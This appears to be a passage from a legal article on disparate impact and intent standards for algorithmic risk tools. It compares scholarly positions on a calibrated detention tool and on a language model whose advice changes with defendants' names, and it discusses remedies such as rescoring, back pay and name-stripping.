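Software makes this presumption easier to apply. The landlord's original tool flagged 2,000 members of group A, and the retrained version flagged 1,800. Rescoring everyone with the retrained version would identify the members of group A who were no longer flagged, and each of them could receive a new decision. No one could have identified the equivalent prisoners on Georgia's death row. The retrained tool also flags 200 more members of group B than the original did, but reopening decisions that had already gone in their favour would be unfair.

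Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, a worker can win compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, while a worker who proves disparate impact can get back pay. Courts have sometimes divided back pay among a group when they could not tell who would have got the jobs. If 40 people were rejected and 20 of them would have been hired under a fair process, each receives half the back pay for one job. If back pay is the only remedy, an agency that knew about a disparity and did nothing owes the same as one that could not have known. A better rule for software would add damages once an agency has seen a reliable test result and kept using the tool without a good reason.

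### Two hard cases

The running example is a hard case. Its calibrated tool flags group A twice as often as group B, but the detention gap between the groups has fallen from 18 points to 16 since judges started using it.

In the other case, a language model advises detention for 30% of defendants of each race. An expert takes 1,000 case files and runs each many times with a typically Black name and with a typically white one. In 60 files, the model advises detention only under the Black name, and in 60 others only under the white name. Trivial edits, such as an added comma, change the advice in just 20 files.

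| Position | Calibrated tool that narrowed the gap | No average gap, but names change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intent only | Lawful unless officials chose it because of race | Probably lawful unless someone intended it |
| Huq | Depends on the costs and benefits to group A | Little objection, since the burdens cancel out |
| Barnes and Chemerinsky | Depends on whether the gap survives proper controls | No group disparity to challenge |
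| Statistics that demand an answer | The agency must explain the flag rates | The group figures raise no question |
| Kleinberg and co-authors | Look for a better outcome, dataset or candidate | Rerunning the tool exposes the problem |
| Kim and Eisler | The usual three steps apply | Outside their argument, which covers gaps between groups |

The narrower gap is an argument against suspending the first tool, but not against repairing it. The tool could pass or fail Huq's test. If the flagged people have a 60% risk of a minor crime and the break-even point for group A is 70%, the tool does that group net harm, even though it is calibrated and the gap has shrunk. Banks and colleagues point out that removing one disparity often creates another, and that disparate impact law offers little guidance on choosing between them. A repair that uses better data avoids some of this conflict, since it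 can reduce the gap without making a flag mean different things for different groups.

The intent standard also produces an awkward result. If the county bought the tool to narrow the gap, then on Justice Alito's reasoning a member of group B might have a claim, although the county would have been safe if it had bought the same tool without thinking about race.

The second tool is a harder case for the group standards because they cannot detect its discrimination. Its average is 30% for each race, even though a name decides the advice in 12% of files. Under Zatz's theory, the tool discriminates because each of those people is treated worse on account of status, but the group comparisons he usually relies on do not identify them. *Connecticut v. Teal* also supports finding discrimination, since the Court held that fair overall results do not excuse unfairness to an individual.

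The intent position has the opposite problem. Its basic premise is that people should be judged as individuals and not by race, and this tool violates that premise more clearly than the calibrated one does. But the tool would be found lawful under the position's rule of proof, because nobody meant it to respond to names. A name also wouldn't necessarily count as a racial classification. Banks and colleagues cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which the Court treated a reason for removing jurors as race-neutral even though it might exclude many Latinos.

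The expert should also check whether the changes follow a pattern. If the model is harsher to Black names in drug cases and to white names in fraud cases, the average hides two ordinary disparities that figures broken down by charge would show. If the changes follow no pattern, the model is erratic in a way that depends on race.

The remedies for this tool are unusually simple. The court can strip names from the files before the model reads them, which treats everyone alike and raises no constitutional difficulty, though dialect and other clues to race would remain. If the model's advice changes when only the name in a defendant's file is changed, he should get a new hearing, because rerunning his own file provides the kind of individual evidence that McCleskey lacked.
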